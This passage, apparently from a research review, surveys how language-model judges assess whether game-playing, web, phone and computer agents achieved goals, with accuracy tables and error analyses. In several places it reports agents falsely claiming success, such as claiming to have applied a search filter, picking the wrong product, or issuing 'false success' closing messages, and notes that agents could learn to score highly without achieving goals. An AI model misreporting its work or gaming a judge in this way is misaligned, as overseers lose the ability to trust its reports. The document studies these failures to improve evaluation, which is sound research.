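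The five errors in 21 are in the prompt's demonstrations, not the model's output, so they don't give an error rate for LMA3. The model might copy the errors, or it might learn only the format and identify the steps correctly. No one has measured which it does. When Colas and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, they counted successes and failures but didn't score the step numbers.

### Dating subgoals on a computer

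*OSWorld-Pro*, published in September 2026, provides the best recent measurement of step-level judging. It has 305 computer tasks, such as preparing a business report with a spreadsheet, a document and slides. The tasks average 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. The trajectories average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. The record of each step contains a screenshot, the action and the agent's reasoning.

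Human annotators labelled each step with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. The guidelines define completion as the first full achievement in the final attempt, so an earlier completion no longer counts if the agent restarts or changes method. Checking a completed subgoal or closing menus afterwards doesn't count as completing it again. Two people applying these rules independently agreed closely on completion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.940 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

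The language-model judge gets the whole trajectory in a single call. An early version made a separate call for each pair of step and subgoal, and a later one went through the steps in order, with a list of the subgoals targeted so far. The single call was cheaper, but it could contain hundreds of screenshots, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large.

The step scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for yes labels and the F1 for no labels. F1 combines precision and recall. Plain accuracy would be misleading because only about 10.6% of steps complete a subgoal. A judge that always answered no would be right 89.4% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 47 out of 100. The subgoal score is the percentage of subgoals whose final status the judge gets right, regardless of the step. The task score is 100 minus the average difference between the judge's percentage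 of completed subgoals and the annotators' percentage.

| Judge and reasoning effort | Completion at each step | Subgoal | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 97.6 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 67.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 86.8 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 94.3 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 82.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 80.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
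| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 94.8 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 81.2 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 87.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 93.3 | 91.2 | 89.6 |

At maximum effort, all three models come close to the second human on completion, and each does much better than without reasoning. The improvement is largest for Sol, the most expensive model, which has the lowest completion score of the three without reasoning. But Terra does slightly worse at low effort than with reasoning off, and *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that a small budget may cut the reasoning short. The long input accounts for most of the cost, so going from no reasoning to maximum effort raises Sol's output nearly sixfold but its total cost by only about a third.

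More reasoning made Sol better at recognising when a subgoal was complete but worse at judging whether one was feasible. Its feasibility score fell from 67.5 without reasoning to 61.9 at maximum effort, as it became more optimistic about what was possible. The annotators labelled 15.3% of cases infeasible, while Sol labelled 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort.

The completion score also makes the judge look more accurate than it is. A step counts toward the score only if the judge has already labelled the subgoal, its feasibility and its progress correctly, and Sol's macro-F1 for progress is only 74.7 at maximum effort. Sol's completion score of 94.3 is therefore not the share of completions that it assigns to the right step. The subgoal score doesn't measure that share either, because it doesn't take the step into account.

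Some of this should carry over to games. Like LMA3's judge, this one is given a list of goals and a full record, and must identify the step at which the agent completed each goal. But its subgoals come in a fixed order and the prompt forbids returning to an earlier one, which rules out many wrong answers. LMA3's goals are unordered, can overlap and may not have been achieved at all. However, LMA3's record is text, and a line such as "You roast the white onion with the oven" is much easier to interpret than a screenshot.

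### Locating the step that caused a failure

Most other work on dating events in agent records is about failures. Given a failed run, a judge has to find the *decisive error*, the step responsible for the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

*t*_fail = min { *t* : every possible continuation of *τ*₀:ₜ fails }

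The definition of the failure step is harder to apply than that of the completion step, because it depends on what could still happen and not only on what has happened so far. Suppose a recipe requires a roasted potato and the agent fries the only one. Failure is inevitable from that moment, but a reader who doesn't know whether there is another potato can't tell that it is.

Papers also define the decisive error differently. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later, Chen and colleagues blame the fact-checking agent because the run could still have been saved. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, define it as the earliest step that introduces the responsible mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that some runs contain several plausible failure points. A method can therefore be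 marked wrong for choosing the mistake that best explains the outcome when the dataset labels the first one. Trained annotators also disagree about the step. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, their agreement was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.940 for completion in *OSWorld-Pro*, but it fits the idea that people can locate successes more easily than failures.

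The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by systems in which several language-model agents work together. It has 126 short logs from automatically assembled teams and 58 mostly longer ones from a hand-designed team. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 alone found the exact step in 38.8% of the short logs and 18.9% of the long ones. A method that traces dependencies between steps raised these rates to 46.0% and 29.1%. *AgenTracer* reported that the reasoning models of its time were generally less than 10% accurate, and that a small model trained for the task did better than much larger ones. These figures are far below the scores in *OSWorld-Pro*, but the judges are older or smaller, and finding one exact step is a stricter test than labelling every step.

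Methods that score each step separately tend to place a failure later than it occurred. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe how an early mistake spoils the steps that follow, which then look worse than the mistake itself. In one log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and then spends many steps trying to recover. These methods tend to pick one of those later steps instead of step 12.

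Their remedy is to score each step for suspicion using the internal activity of a language model reading the log, rather than ask a model for a verdict. The method then uses the model's attention (how strongly it draws on earlier text) to pass suspicion scores back from later steps to the steps they depend on. On the short Who&When logs, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%, whereas simply choosing the earliest of the five most suspicious steps lowered it to 21.2%. So the improvement comes from following the dependencies rather than from a general preference for earlier steps.

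Something similar could happen with achievements in a game. The potato the player slices at step 85 may appear as a sliced potato in later room descriptions, so evidence of the achievement accumulates after step 85, and a judge might choose a later step instead. This is only an analogy, and the evidence from failures doesn't establish that judges of games make this error.

### How the length of the record matters

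Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested the same judge, GPT-4o, on logs of very different lengths. The table shows how often it found the exact step without knowing the right answer to the task. "All at once" puts the whole log in one prompt, "step by step" provides it gradually, and ErrorProbe is a more elaborate method that uses a second component to verify the diagnosis.

| Logs | Average steps | All at once | Step by step | ErrorProbe |
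|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic teams | 8.7 | 14.8% | 20.6% | 38.6% |
| CORRECT-Error | 10.1 | 28.4% | 44.5% | 59.5% |
| TraceElephant, automatic teams | 20.5 | 16.3% | 14.0% | 27.1% |
| TraceElephant, hand-designed team | 29.3 | 5.8% | 13.0% | 28.3% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | 51.6 | 6.9% | 13.8% | 21.8% |

Accuracy is generally lower on the longer logs, but length isn't the only cause. The first two sets have logs of similar length but very different results, and the sets also differ in their tasks and in the agents that produced the logs. Some decline is inevitable when the test requires an exact match, because a random guess is right one time in ten on a ten-step log and less than one time in a hundred on the longest Who&When log, which has 130 steps.

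The distance between the predicted and true steps is more informative, as long as it is compared with random guessing. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that most predictions on the short Who&When logs fall within five steps of the true one. But these logs have at most ten steps, and two steps picked at random from a ten-step log are within five of each other 80% of the time. On the long logs, many predictions miss by more than 30 steps, which in a game would be a different part of play.

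Where the event occurs in a log can affect accuracy as much as the log's length. Chen and colleagues divided each log in TraceElephant, their dataset of 220 failed runs, into thirds. For the hand-designed team, the judge found 8% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first third, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those in the last. They suggest that early planning mistakes have no visible effect until much later. For the other two systems they tested, accuracy hardly depended on position.

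Missing information also lowers accuracy. With the whole log in one prompt, accuracy fell from 28% to 16% when Chen and colleagues removed the inputs each agent had received and the description of the system. LMA3's judge has more to work with, since its record includes every command and reply. With the full inputs, feeding in the log step by step was less accurate than giving it all at once (16.7% against 28.1%), the reverse of the usual result on Who&When. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the later prompts becoming too long for the model to use well.

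LMA3's 25-step episodes are short by these standards, and each step is usually a line or two of text, so length was probably not its main problem. Length would matter more in a game that lasts hundreds of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* has records that long but doesn't break down its scores by length, and the other studies look for the step at which a failure occurred rather than the step at which a goal was achieved.

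A text game would be a good place to measure the effect on achievements. *Who&When Pro* gets reliable labels by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then introducing an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs in which the step of the error is known. Labeling would take even less work in CookingWorld, where a program can find the step at which any of the 69 hand-coded goals was completed in any episode. A researcher could compare that step with the judge's answer, with and without reasoning, in records of different lengths.

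## How other game-playing systems use a language model as judge

LMA3's judge reads the whole record of an episode and answers yes or no for each goal. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also asks GPT-3 for a yes or no about complete games. Other systems show a model less or ask it a different question. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the goal with a short video clip, and *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) compares it with a one-line caption of the agent's latest action. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the model sees only the player's final state. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) mostly asks which of two moments in a game shows more progress.

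| Study | Game | What the model receives | What it returns | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Minecraft | 16 frames of video | a score | F1 of 97.4 to 100 on four tasks |
| Du and colleagues | Crafter | a caption of one step | a score | 11% false negatives with a learned captioner |
| Wang and colleagues | Minecraft | the player's final state | yes or no, and a critique | none |
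| Kwon and colleagues | bargaining and matrix games | the outcome or the full negotiation | yes or no, or a list of outcomes | 61% to 91% |
| Klissarov and colleagues | NetHack, Wordle and others | two observations | a preference | none |

These results are out of date because the models are several generations old. But the differences between the designs matter as much as before, because even a better model can't use information that its input leaves out.

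### Captions and clips

Colas and colleagues contrast LMA3 with MineDojo and with Du and colleagues' ELLM. In their example, a judge has to connect at least three events to decide whether the agent achieved the goal "bring the onion to the counter after you've opened and closed the dishwasher".

ELLM can't do this. It trains an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where a language model suggests goals such as "chop tree". After each step, a captioner describes the transition, meaning the observation before the action, the action and the observation after it. (Colas and colleagues call this a single state, which is slightly too narrow.) A small language model, *E*, then turns the caption *c* and the goal *g* into vectors, and ELLM computes their cosine similarity:

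Δ(*c*, *g*) = *E*(*c*) · *E*(*g*) / (‖*E*(*c*)‖ ‖*E*(*g*)‖)

The agent gets a reward of Δ if Δ is above a threshold, and nothing otherwise. No model decides whether the agent achieved the goal. In the onion example, the caption of the last step would mention an onion and a counter, so it would resemble the goal whether or not the agent had touched the dishwasher.

Similarity also causes errors on simple goals. In most of the experiments, the captions came from the simulator, but Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 human and 900 synthetic labels. With its captions, the reward missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed every case of chopping grass, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. False positives were common too. An agent that chopped a tree was usually also rewarded for chopping grass, since goals that share words have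 similar vectors. Agents trained with the captioner did worse than those trained with simulator captions, but still did fairly well.

In a second environment, a simulated household called Housekeep, ELLM did ask a language model for a yes or no, without reasoning, on whether an object belonged in a certain place. The model recognised 50% to 87.5% of the places that people had called right, depending on the room, and 87.6% to 94.0% of those they had called wrong. Some of its apparent mistakes were reasonable, such as putting a vase on a living-room table. The model was judging which goals make sense, not what the agent had done, but a judge of "tidy up the kitchen" also has to decide where objects belong.

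MineDojo's model, MineCLIP, learned from 640,000 pairs of YouTube clips and transcripts to score how well a clip matches a piece of text. A threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no verdict. To test MineCLIP, Fan and colleagues had people select 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories for each of four tasks: finding a Nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. The F1 scores were between 97.4 and 100.

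But a single picture is probably enough to recognise any of these four achievements. One version of MineCLIP averages the frames, ignoring their order, and it did at least as well on every task as the version that uses the order. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well MineCLIP judges goals with several stages, and a 16-frame clip would rarely contain all the stages anyway.

On these tasks, MineDojo used MineCLIP as the only reward during training and then as the judge of whether the trained agents had succeeded. An agent that learned to get a high score without achieving the goal would therefore have counted as a success.

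### Voyager and the final state

Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 writes a program for the current task, the game runs it, and a second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. If it is, Voyager stores the program in a library of skills and moves on. If not, the judge's critique goes into the prompt for the next attempt. After four rounds without success, Voyager tries another task.

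The judge receives the player's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, along with nearby blocks and the contents of known chests. Its reply has three fields, in this order: reasoning, success and critique. Like LMA3's judge, it therefore reasons before giving a verdict, but it has no record of what happened and must infer events from the information it receives. The prompt includes solved examples of such inferences. The last column below lists hypothetical errors in these inferences, not ones that Wang and colleagues observed.

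| Task | Evidence that counts as success | Possible false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | four logs in the inventory | the player already had some of them |
| Kill 1 zombie | rotten flesh in the inventory | the flesh came from an earlier fight |
| Eat something | a full hunger bar | the bar was full before |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | farmland and wheat nearby | the wheat was already growing there |

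A log of the player's actions would settle all four cases. Wang and colleagues describe only one error, a false negative in which the judge didn't recognise spider string as a sign that the player had killed a spider.

The judge's limits also affect what Voyager learns. The prompt for proposing new tasks rules out any that can't be verified from the player's status, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given size. It excludes building, placing, planting and trading, even though the judge's prompt includes an example of planting. When Wang and colleagues wanted Voyager to build a house, people served as critics because the available version of GPT-4 couldn't process images.

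Wang and colleagues measured how much the check contributes by removing it and letting Voyager go through four rounds of programming on every task. Voyager then discovered 73% fewer distinct items, a larger drop than when they removed either of the other two kinds of feedback, the game's messages and the program's error reports. This is good evidence that the check helps, because the count depends on what the agent collected and not on the judge's opinion. However, the experiment removed the verdict and the critique together, so it doesn't separate their effects, and it didn't test a judge that answers without reasoning. The researchers report how accurately Voyager retrieves stored skills, based on 309 samples, but not how accurate the judge is. A similar test of the verdicts would have shown how many of those skills deserved to be stored.

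### GPT-3 as a reward function

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3's answers as the reward during training. They chose goals that a short program could check, and tested GPT-3's accuracy by comparing its answers with the program's. Their usual prompt has four parts: a description of the game, the user's goal (as a definition or as labelled examples), the episode as text, and a question about whether the agent's behaviour satisfies the goal.

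In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The agent is the second player, and the user might want it to reject offers below 30% of the sum. The matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, have two players and four possible outcomes, and GPT-3 had to list the outcomes with a certain property, such as the greatest total reward. In the third game, an agent called Alice negotiates with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps, and the goal is for Alice to negotiate in a particular style.

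| Game | GPT-3's labelling accuracy | Baseline's labelling accuracy | Agent trained on GPT-3's labels | Agent trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 84% |

The baseline in the first and third games is a small classifier trained on the same examples as in the prompt. In the matrix games, it is GPT-3 without a stated goal. The figure for matrix games is low partly because a single wrong outcome in the list meant a score of zero. The agent had to learn only one right outcome, so an incomplete list could still train it properly. GPT-3 also did worse on most of these goals when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the rewards. They suspect that its training data included the standard versions of the games.

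The negotiation task is the closest to LMA3's task. A "stubborn" Alice keeps repeating a proposal and a "versatile" Alice never repeats one, so the judge must compare steps across the record. The other two styles, "competitive" and "push-over", depend only on who ends up with more points.

On the versatile style, GPT-3 and the small classifier were about equally accurate, but the classifier labeled 96% of the negotiations as failures, when about 70% were. This made it nearly useless as a reward function, because an agent that almost never gets a reward has little to learn from. The agent trained on GPT-3's labels did much better.

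Kwon and colleagues also tested how explanations in the prompt affected GPT-3's labelling accuracy. When the Ultimatum Game prompt contained a single example, removing its explanation lowered accuracy by an average of 31.67%. For the stubborn negotiating style, they changed one part of the prompt at a time. Accuracy was 97% with the original prompt, 91% with synonyms for "stubborn", 93% with different example negotiations, and 79% when they reworded the explanations or left them out.

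This is mainly evidence about describing the goal, rather than evidence for chain-of-thought reasoning. One rejected offer doesn't show whether the user objects to the percentage or to the amount of money, and an explanation makes that clearer. Examples with explanations also encourage the model to write its own explanations, so the two effects are mixed. In the negotiation prompt, though, each explanation comes after the yes or no, so a model that copied this format wouldn't reason before its verdict. The matrix-game prompt asked GPT-3 to think step by step. Kwon and colleagues chose that wording while tuning the prompt on one of the games, and they don't report accuracy without it.

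They also replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2. Labelling accuracy fell by an average of 15%, but the accuracy of the trained agents fell by 49%, so a modest drop in the quality of the verdicts can evidently make the trained agents much worse.

### Preferences, scores and code

Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways of getting a reward from a model: having it state a preference between two observations, having it score one observation from 0 to 5, having it write a program that computes the reward, and comparing vectors, as ELLM does. They trained agents on each kind of reward in four settings: small web tasks (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and a simulated robot arm (MetaWorld). The judges were mostly small open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images.

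Only preferences worked in all four settings. Direct scores were nearly as good on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack, and comparing vectors gave the worst results overall. Reward programs depended on extra information. On the robot tasks, a program that GPT-4o wrote from images led to 0% success without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. Programs that used the robot's sensor readings led to 5% success without background knowledge about the environment and 76% with it. PaliGemma's preferences led to 72% success without a demonstration or background knowledge.

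A preference is not yet a reward. Klissarov and colleagues collected many of them and fitted a function *r* so that the probability of preferring observation *o*₁ to *o*₂ is

*P*(*o*₁ ≻ *o*₂) = exp *r*(*o*₁) / (exp *r*(*o*₁) + exp *r*(*o*₂))

If *r* is higher by 1 for the first observation, the probability is about 73%. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would leave them unchanged, and no particular value of *r* corresponds to "achieved". The method can show an agent that it is getting closer, and in a simple grid world the reward highlighted picking up the key and opening the door. But it can't be used to determine whether the agent achieved a goal or at which step, and LMA3 needs both.

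Like captions, preferences between single observations leave out the history of play. To encourage exploration in NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues had the model compare two sequences of observations and prefer the less repetitive one. This worked, but failed when the fitted reward could depend only on the current observation. The result comes from a much harder game and supports the argument for LMA3's design, although the judge's task was different.

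The study does not report how often the judge chose the wrong observation. It evaluates the preferences indirectly, by comparing the fitted rewards with value functions, which estimate how much reward an agent can still expect from a given state. In Wordle, the fitted rewards almost perfectly matched the value function of a nearly optimal player. Agents trained on preferences also scored about as well on average as agents trained on human-designed rewards (89.93 against 86.3), though the judge had received further training for the robot tasks.

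In the three text settings, Klissarov and colleagues prompted the judge to write an analysis before its preference. For Wordle and NetHack, they also prompted it to recall what it knew about the game. They tested prompting techniques on models that played the games but not on the judges, so it is unknown whether the analysis improved the preferences. When they changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, the preferences no longer matched good play, and adding hints about the new rules to the prompt fixed this.

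### Gameplay video in 2026

Recent work still relies on the game's own score where there is one. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tests models on writing programs that play 16 games. It runs each program with ten random seeds and uses the scores the program gets.

*PlaySuite* (2026) instead has models watch videos of agents playing small independent games. A judge marks whether the agent reached each of nine milestones and rates its overall progress on a five-level scale. Six people labelled 60 of these videos without knowing which agent was playing, and four models judged the same videos.

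| Judge | Agreement with people on milestones | Progress within one level of a person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 77.9% | 81.2% |

The human raters were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time, so the two Qwen models did nearly as well as another person. This standard is fairly lenient, since two raters picking levels at random would meet it 52% of the time. The human raters agreed only moderately on progress, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.624, and adding Qwen3.5-9B as a seventh rater lowered it slightly to 0.605. The milestone figures are more comparable to LMA3's yes-or-no verdicts, but they don't separate false positives from false negatives. Model size made little difference here, as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen matched the one three times as large.

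*SWE-Game* (2026) found that executable checks, which run a game's code, were more accurate than a model judging from video. The paper evaluates games built by coding agents, not how well anyone plays them. It tested both methods on 1,200 human-labelled statements about the games' mechanics and content. The executable checks accepted 411 of 452 correct statements and rejected 705 of 748 defective ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was 92.59%. The video judge's was about 78.41%, and its rate of detecting defects was 18.85 percentage points lower. These figures imply that the video judge accepted about 81% of the correct statements and about one in four defective ones, compared with one in 17 defective ones for the executable checks.

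## Why judges accept failures and reject successes

Studies of game-playing agents seldom describe the mistakes their judges make. Colas and colleagues compared the verdicts of LMA3's judge with human labels on 100 trajectories, 56 successes and 44 failures. The judge got about 9% of each group wrong, about nine trajectories in total, but the researchers don't describe any of these errors. Most of the evidence on why verdicts go wrong comes from studies of agents that use websites, phones and computers.

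### How often judges approve failures

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 web trajectories from four language-model agents. The agents' tasks, taken from five benchmarks, range from online shopping to scheduling in office software. Six experts decided whether each attempt had succeeded. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

The most precise of the twelve judges was GPT-4o with an accessibility tree, a text outline of the elements on the final page. It recognised 83.1% of the successes, but its precision was only 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it approved were failures. The least precise judge, at 52.5%, was given summaries of how the pages had changed. The benchmarks' own rules erred the other way, approving fewer failures but missing more than four in ten successes.

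The choice of evaluator therefore changes how good an agent looks. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks that involve images, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 35.9% according to the experts, 47.8% according to the GPT-4o judge and 17.4% according to the rules.

Precision also varied between benchmarks. The same judge reached 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but only 63.0% on WorkArena++, whose tasks are longer and have several parts. Part of this drop may be due to the agents' low success rates, which ranged from 9% to 18% on WorkArena++.

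The experts' labels are also disputable. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 trajectories that these experts had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures. Rosset and colleagues' guidelines are strict about side effects, such as buying a warranty when the user wanted only the product. Under those guidelines, the judges' precision would probably be lower than reported.

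People also overlook failures. In another part of the same study, annotators judged web trajectories on their own and then read an automatic judge's explanation of its verdict. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had missed, although some annotators may have deferred to the judge.

Newer models are more accurate but still lean towards approval, a tendency called agreement bias. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled trajectories from websites, phones and desktop computers. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. On 284 hard cases, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on, the best judge was right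 only 69.7% of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have done about as well, because about 70% of these attempts were failures.

### What judges overlook

Lù and colleagues examined the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge and described four kinds. They gave one example of each, all false positives, but did not report how many mistakes of each kind they found.

The first is a mismatch between the agent's account and the screen. In one case, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Without screenshots, a judge has little to check such a statement against.

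The second kind is misleading reasoning, such as the agent's false claim, described earlier, that it had applied a search filter.

A judge can also miss a detail in the instruction. One agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped without buying it. Its closing message mentioned only finding the cereal, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it.

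In the last kind of error, the judge misreads an action. One user asked for the minimum driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent got the time onto the screen but then used the action for reporting that a task can't be done instead of answering. The judge noted that the time was visible and approved the attempt, even though the user never received an answer.

In the cereal and travel-time cases, the agent completed most of the task and the judge overlooked what was missing, an error that doesn't depend on a false claim by the agent. This seems to be the more common problem, because Sun and colleagues found that approving an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was every judge's most frequent error. But the causes can overlap, since an agent may also claim to have finished a task it left incomplete.

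Showing the judge more of the page doesn't necessarily help. Lù and colleagues varied what a GPT-4o mini judge received in addition to the agent's reasoning and actions:

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot lowered precision by 2.4 points, and Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracts the judge. But the tree also raised recall by 3.4 points, so the judge may just have become more lenient. These are small differences from one small model. More strikingly, the judge was almost as precise when it couldn't see the page at all, so it must have based most of its approvals on what the agent wrote and did.

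The choice of screenshots mattered just as little in the tests by Sun and colleagues, whose judges normally received the last five. Replacing these with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point.

### Strict and permissive judges

False negatives are better documented for phone agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 trajectories in which four agents attempt tasks in 68 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each trajectory, and 53% were successes. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models, and also tested using the judges to rank and train agents. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the highest came from the researchers' own simple method, which gave Gemini 3 Flash the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots.

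To find errors that didn't depend on one prompt, Wang and colleagues looked for trajectories that a model misjudged with at least four of the five methods taken from earlier benchmarks. GPT-5-mini had 48 of these, of which 30 were false negatives. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78, of which 71 were false positives. Only 22 trajectories were on both lists. The researchers then assigned each error a cause:

| Cause | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
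|---|---|---|---|
| *Successes rejected* | | | |
| Relying on the last screen | The agent creates a folder, then moves to another screen | 12 | 1 |
| Not recognising a valid success | The task is to start chatting, and the judge expects a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| No visible result | The agent adds songs to a queue but never opens the queue | 7 | 1 |
| No confirmation | The agent makes an account private, but no screen confirms it | 2 | 1 |
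| *Failures accepted* | | | |
| Missed condition | The agent opens a parking lot on the map without checking that it is the nearest | 5 | 27 |
| Partly done | The agent writes a note but doesn't save it | 5 | 27 |
| Right-looking screen | The agent finds a list of flights but doesn't identify the cheapest | 8 | 17 |

These counts make GPT-5-mini look strict and Qwen permissive, but the balance also depends on what the judge receives. The next table shows the share of real successes and real failures that each model recognised with each method. (The shares for failures follow from the recall and balanced accuracy that Wang and colleagues report.)

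| What the judge receives | GPT-5-mini: successes | GPT-5-mini: failures | Qwen: successes | Qwen: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 95% | 86% | 92% | 78% |
| All screenshots, with the actions marked on them | 96% | 85% | 98% | 60% |
| Actions and screen contents as text | 89% | 88% | 91% | 77% |
| Last screen and a summary of the steps | 75% | 91% | 95% | 73% |
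| Last screen only | 62% | 93% | 83% | 80% |
| Screenshots, checked against a list of subgoals the model wrote | 64% | 94% | 82% | 78% |

GPT-5-mini rejected 38% of the real successes when it saw only the last screen, but about 4% when it saw all the screenshots, so much of its strictness comes from missing evidence. Qwen rejected fewer successes than GPT-5-mini when it saw less, but it approved more failures with every method.

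The third row is the closest to LMA3 because the judge reads a text record of the whole episode. GPT-5-mini was about equally good at recognising successes and failures from this record, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 67% of the successes with the same method.

The last row may reflect a different problem. With this method, the model breaks the task into subgoals and then checks each one. Rosset and colleagues found that models writing such lists often add requirements that the task never contained, so an agent can do everything the user asked and still be judged a failure. They also found that a model that writes and applies its criteria in the same call tends to fit them to what the agent did. Their solution was to have the model write the criteria before it sees the trajectory.

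A stronger model doesn't necessarily remove these errors. Rosset and colleagues took two existing judges for web agents and replaced the models in them with GPT-5.2. On 140 trajectories, the results were as follows:

| Judge | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 67% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 70% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 72% |
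| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 64% |

With the newer model, WebJudge accepted far fewer failures but rejected many more successes, and it became less accurate overall. The researchers' own system, which uses GPT-5.2 with a more elaborate procedure, accepted only 1% of the failures but still rejected 32% of the successes.

Prompt wording can address some false negatives. The prompt in Wang and colleagues' simple method includes the rule that an agent may complete a task partway through, and that later actions don't matter unless they undo the result. LMA3's prompt doesn't include this rule, but its solved examples include goals that the player completes several steps before the end.

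### Showing the judge the agent's reasoning

An agent's account of its actions is not evidence that they happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a failed run a "false success" when the agent claims in its final message to have done something it never completed. The account may still help a judge by explaining what the agent was trying to do or what it saw on a screen that the judge doesn't have.

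On phones, the agent's reasoning had a small average effect on the judges' accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave their judges the agent's actions and three screenshots, with or without its reasoning. The reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's at 83.8%. When the judges also received a text description of the screen's elements, the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 3.2 points and again did not change Qwen's.

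Sun and colleagues got a similar result on their mix of platforms. Removing the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.8 points, but 11.6% of the verdicts switched between yes and no. Some of these changes were due to chance, since repeating the same call at temperature 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Removing both the actions and the reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts.

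Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative and that this explains their leniency. The first claim is better supported than the second. The text they removed included a record of the agent's actions as well as its opinions. Accuracy fell when it was removed, so the text was useful on the whole. Showing that it also makes judges lenient would require comparing the false positives with and without it.

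Reasoning has a much larger effect when the judge has no other evidence. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers to factual questions were correct. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning of the model that wrote it. The table gives results for 500 questions, converted from shares of all answers into separate shares of the correct answers and of the wrong answers. In each pair, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with reasoning.

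| Judge | Model that answered | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% |
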